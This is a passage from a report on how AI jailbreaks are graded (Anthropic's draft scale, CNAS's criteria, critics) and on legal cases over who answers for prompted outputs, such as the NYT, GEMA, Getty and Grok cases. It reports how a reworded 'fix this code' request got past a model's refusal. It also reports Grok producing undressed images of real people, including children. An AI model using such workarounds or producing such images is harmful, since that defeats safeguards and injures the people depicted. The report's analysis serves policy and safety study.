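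The scale starts from what anyone could find out with existing tools, rather than from what one user believes, as the leakage formula of Glukhov and colleagues does. A beginner who has never heard of a vulnerability scanner might therefore learn a great deal from an answer that scores zero on the scale.

If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, this choice of starting point lowers the score of every Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocks the same skills, because attackers now have an alternative. The lower score correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but the world is no safer.

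The Amazon finding would probably have scored CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If an assessor found even a small capability gain, the level could rise sharply, because the other three scores would then count. "Fix this code" is short and works on more than one flaw, and anyone has been able to read about it in the news since June. The manual steps would lower its score for ease, though. Anthropic and the government could both have accepted this scale and still disagreed about the result, because they disagreed about the capability gain.

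### The CNAS axes

Four days before the controls ended, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed its own criteria. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) called the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak contested and recommended judging future cases by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Most of these correspond to Anthropic's axes:

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's axis | CNAS axis |
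|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the output, given what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different requests does it work for? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion, which includes how many people can reproduce it |
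| Does it last beyond a single exchange? | None | Depth |

Depth describes whether a jailbreak works only for a single question and answer or keeps working while a model carries out a long task on its own. CNAS mentions an example from Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, in which the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to tasks with many steps within days. The Amazon technique would probably rate low on depth, since people had to do part of the work between prompts.

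The proposals differ more in who grades the attacks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and match the government's response to the risk. The government would then make the cross-model comparison that Anthropic made itself after the order. Anthropic's draft relies on shared criteria, which the company proposed to use to decide how urgently it responds to new reports.

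### Criticism and later versions

The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a reasonable start but warns that CVSS has often misled its users, because it rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The four criteria would likewise give a technique the same score whether it was used on a customer-service chatbot, where it could be a nuisance, or on a model that controls a company's live servers, where it could be a disaster.

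Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale that AI companies maintain for their own models. It would prefer one maintained by an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Its author discloses being a founding member of an OWASP project to score AI vulnerabilities.

Researchers who report jailbreaks have a related complaint. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee any action. A common severity scale would let both sides argue in the same terms, but a company that assigns the scores could still settle every disagreement in its own favour.

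In late November, Anthropic's page still called the CJS scale an early draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system also modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

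### What a grade leaves open

An agreed grade might have prevented the shutdown, because officials who accepted a rating of CJS-0 would have had little reason to recall a model. But a grade wouldn't resolve Moussouris's objection to calling the technique a bypass at all. Even the lowest grade, which is for jailbreaks that give attackers nothing, classifies the technique as a jailbreak.

The definitions that accompany the two proposals don't fit the case well either. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, but "fix this code" must be one of the most common requests a coding model receives. CNAS describes a jailbreak as a forbidden prompt wrapped in additional content, but the researchers' second request was shorter than the first and added nothing to it. Both organisations still treat the technique as a jailbreak because a reworded request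 got much of what the model had refused to provide. The technique probably meets the definition by Wei and colleagues for the same reason.

Whether that definition applies depends on which request counts as the plain one. The researchers had just met a refusal and were looking for a way around it, so their plain request was the security review, and "fix this code" was a successful workaround. But a programmer with a broken program who types "fix this code" is making a plain request. The researchers did find a gap between what Anthropic's classifier blocked and what the model would reveal in another form, and Anthropic had reason to examine it. The gap is not evidence of what the next person to type the same words intends, and a company that treated the prompt alone as evidence of circumvention would have to suspect a large share of its ordinary customers.

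## Who answers for an output that the prompt dictated?

A company sued over its model's output can blame the person who wrote the prompt, and this defence sounds more convincing the more of the output the prompt dictated. Courts in New York, Munich and London have considered versions of it in cases about newspaper articles, song lyrics and watermarked photographs. The social network X made a similar argument when its users asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs.

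### The New York Times and its own opening sentences

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train language models. The newspaper said the models could reproduce long passages from those articles, and Exhibit J of its complaint showed ChatGPT doing so.

In February 2024, OpenAI responded that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), from the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the motion at length. OpenAI wrote that the results took tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and relied on "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. It added that the prompts contained parts of the articles they were meant to extract, and that "normal people" did not use ChatGPT this way. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking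 ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), the Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article could be enough to make GPT-4 produce memorised text.

Both descriptions could be true. Typing the start of an article works much like a prefill, because a model that has memorised the article is likely to continue it. A reader might do this after running into a paywall, which often leaves those first sentences on the screen. And if a prompt supplies 30 words and the model correctly adds the next 300, those 300 words came from the model.

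The hacking allegation had little to do with what OpenAI's motion requested. The motion asked the court to dismiss the claims over contributory infringement, the removal of copyright information, unfair competition, and copying that took place more than three years earlier. It didn't ask the court to dismiss the main claim, that OpenAI itself had infringed copyright.

How people actually use ChatGPT mattered most to the claim of contributory infringement, that OpenAI had helped its users infringe, because it depended on users having infringed. Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let that claim continue in his April 2025 *Opinion* (2025). He found it plausible that users had infringed, given the examples of copied output and the "widely publicized" cases of infringement, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against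 OpenAI Alive* (2025). A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Stein did not decide whether the prompts were contrived. In March 2026, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, Bloomberg Law reported.

The Times then dropped the claim for an unrelated reason. In 2026, the US Supreme Court held in a case between the internet provider Cox and Sony that contributory liability requires intent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the defendant actively induced infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. The Times dropped its claim against OpenAI in June, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The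 same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August, Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users.

The Cox ruling makes it much more important in the United States to know who produces an output. When a user types the opening of an article, OpenAI is responsible only in narrow circumstances if the user makes the copy, but Cox doesn't protect OpenAI if OpenAI makes it. Neither of Stein's rulings settles who makes the copy.

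### Counting copies in real conversations

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports four kinds of evidence about how often its models copy the publishers' articles:

| What the experts examined | Scale | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million | 24 verbatim copies |
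| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | Over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
| "Adversarial" prompts aimed at 19 articles | Over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of the article's content |
| The publishers' own attempts, through the API and with some unreleased models | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those |

This is one side's account, and the publishers dispute its conclusion. The first row is also weak evidence of how often a request for an article succeeds, because most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with newspapers. If only 200 of them asked for an article's text, 24 copies would mean a 12% success rate.

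The publishers' 250 million prompts are less extraordinary than they sound, though OpenAI calls the tests extreme. If the tests covered all 10.8 million works the publishers claim between them, each work got about 23 prompts on average. A share just under 2.6% of those works could also mean more than 250,000 articles.

Still, the rate across all conversations is useful for deciding whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, the question now before the court. One factor is harm to the market for the original, and the Times is unlikely to lose many subscribers over a handful of copies in 20 million conversations. OpenAI compares its figures with those in the Google Books case, which Google won even though the plaintiffs' experts could extract 16% of a book.

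OpenAI had resisted handing over the conversations on privacy grounds, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times hoped to find users getting round its paywall. OpenAI still accuses the Times on the same page of manipulating prompts to force the copying. Stein had not ruled on fair use by November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

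### Nine songs in Munich

The prompts in the Munich case were much simpler. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). OpenAI relied partly on European copyright exceptions for text and data mining.

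On November 11, 2025, the court ruled largely for GEMA, granting an injunction, damages and a right to information. It rejected a lesser claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that the judges found the original lyrics recognisable even in the outputs that contained invented words.

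The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English, from its press release. The prompts were simple, and the models, not the prompts, generated the specific content. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained and operated the models, and was responsible for their design and for what they had memorised.

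Most of these reasons would still apply if a user pasted in the first verse and asked for the second. They would be much weaker if the user pasted in the whole song and asked the model to repeat it, because the model would then contribute none of the lyrics. The court did not need to decide where responsibility shifts to the user. Its decision was not final when the European Audiovisual Observatory described it, and the Observatory thought an appeal very likely. The Observatory also noted that the EU's highest court was considering related questions in a Hungarian case.

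### Getty's captions in London

A week earlier, the English High Court had decided *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a dispute over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of its pictures carried distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Getty said this infringed its trade marks and submitted as evidence pictures it had generated with the model.

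Some of Getty's test prompts used captions from its own photographs. According to Mishcon de Reya, Stability, the company behind the model, admitted that the model could produce watermarks but called the tests "wilful contrivance", since real users would want to avoid a watermark. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) reports that experts on both sides eventually agreed that the captions had probably made watermarks look more common than they were. A likely explanation is that those captions often accompanied watermarked photographs in the training data. The prompt would then cue the watermark without mentioning it, much as "Okay" cued worked reasoning in the experiments with Olmo.

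Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found some trade mark infringement but described it as limited and historic. Lawyers disagree about how far she accepted the objection to the prompts. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* says Stability successfully argued that the prompts were contrived, and Faegre Drinker (2025) says Getty failed to show watermarked images from outside its experiments. But Getty won on some early versions of the model, so the objection cannot have been a complete defence. Differences between the versions partly explain the mixed result. The judge considered how people could access each version and whether they could have got the same output, and Getty had no evidence that British users of the later versions had produced watermarks.

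Getty also argued that Stability, not the user, was responsible for putting the marks on the images, because it had trained the model on watermarked pictures and ran it as a business. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the judge agreed Stability did more than passively enable users. She did not decide whether Stability infringed copyright when a prompt produced a copy of a photograph. Getty had dropped that claim after Stability blocked those prompts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

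### Grok and the users who asked

The Grok case involved realistic prompts. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asked it to undress them or put them in minimal clothing. X responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, and its owner, Elon Musk, said much the same. GB News' *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* reports that posts from the Grok account also included an admission of "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot wrote those posts, so they are weak evidence of what its maker, xAI, believed.

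X then restricted image creation to paying subscribers, and a British minister condemned the move, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. X later said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal.

British law can hold both the user and the company responsible, and the user's guilt doesn't excuse the company's failure to take precautions. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offence to create, or request the creation of, intimate images of people without their consent. Online platforms have separate duties to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under those duties on January 12 and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

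But the duties apply only to certain services. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* explains that Ofcom could not investigate xAI over its separate Grok service because people there neither share content with other users nor search the web in the sense the law requires. The same prompt and photograph could therefore fall within Ofcom's powers on X and outside them elsewhere. The data protection regulator is separately investigating both X and xAI, including whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

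Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content by October 14 and had still made no findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

These edits are transformation requests. OpenAI's usual reason for allowing such requests is that the user already has the material, but that doesn't apply here because the user supplies a harmless photograph and the model adds everything that makes the result harmful.

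### What makes a prompt contrived

| Case | What the prompt supplied | Did real users write such prompts? | Who is responsible for the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Opening words or sentences of an article | Disputed | Undecided |
| GEMA | A simple question | The court treated the prompts as simple | OpenAI, in a first ruling |
| Getty | In some tests, captions from Getty's photographs | Doubtful for the captions | Stability, for some early versions |
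| Grok | A photograph and a request to edit it | Yes | Users for the request; X's own duties under investigation |

Prompt length mattered little. OpenAI objected to the number of attempts and to the article text in the prompts, and a Getty caption may be no longer than an ordinary request for a picture. The Munich judges stressed that the prompts were simple, but a prompt can be both long and simple, for example if it asks for the lyrics of twenty songs.

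Whether the prompt contained the disputed material matters more, but the amount it contained has to be compared with the amount in the output. A user who supplies one sentence and receives a page has shown that the model can reproduce the page. Getty's captions show that a prompt can also bias a test without containing any of the disputed material, if the model learned to associate the prompt's wording with that material.

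Suppose a critic types the first sentence of the last chapter of *The Salt Ledger*, and the companion prints the next two pages. That prompt is good evidence of what the companion can reproduce, even if few readers would think of it, but poor evidence of how many will see those pages. A judge assessing lost sales needs evidence of real use to estimate that number. One contrived prompt may be enough for a judge deciding whether the model itself contains an unlawful copy.

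The European courts reached different conclusions about whether models contain copies. GEMA says the Munich court found copies of the lyrics in ChatGPT's systems. Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* reports that the London judge held that Stable Diffusion contained no copy of any work. The models and the laws differed, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that an elaborate prompt could be far more useful to a copyright owner in Munich than in London.

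### Prompting as circumvention or unauthorised access

OpenAI accused the Times of hacking, but its 2024 motion asked Stein only to dismiss claims against OpenAI, not to hold that the Times or its consultant had broken a computer-misuse law. None of the rulings in the Times, GEMA and Getty cases treated prompting as unlawful circumvention or unauthorised access.

The closest decision concerns web crawling. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumventing robots.txt, a file where website owners list the pages crawlers should leave alone. US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work. Judge Stein rejected the claim in December 2025 because robots.txt does not control access in the required sense. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) explains that such a measure must require "the application of information,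 or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work.

A model's refusal is more of an obstacle than robots.txt, because a crawler can ignore the file but a refusal keeps the text from the user. It still fits the definition awkwardly, because the developer decides what the model refuses, often without consulting the copyright owner, and there is usually no password or procedure that would let an authorised reader through. The Times would be an especially strange defendant, since it owned the articles it tried to extract. A case against someone who tricked a chatbot into printing another person's novel would test the law better.

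Liability under computer-misuse laws generally depends on whether a person had permission to use a system or reach particular data. ChatGPT's customers have permission to send it prompts, so a prompt that breaks the terms of use looks more like a breach of contract than unauthorised access. The case for unauthorised access would be much stronger if someone used a prompt to make an AI agent open another customer's private files, because the user would have no right to see those files.
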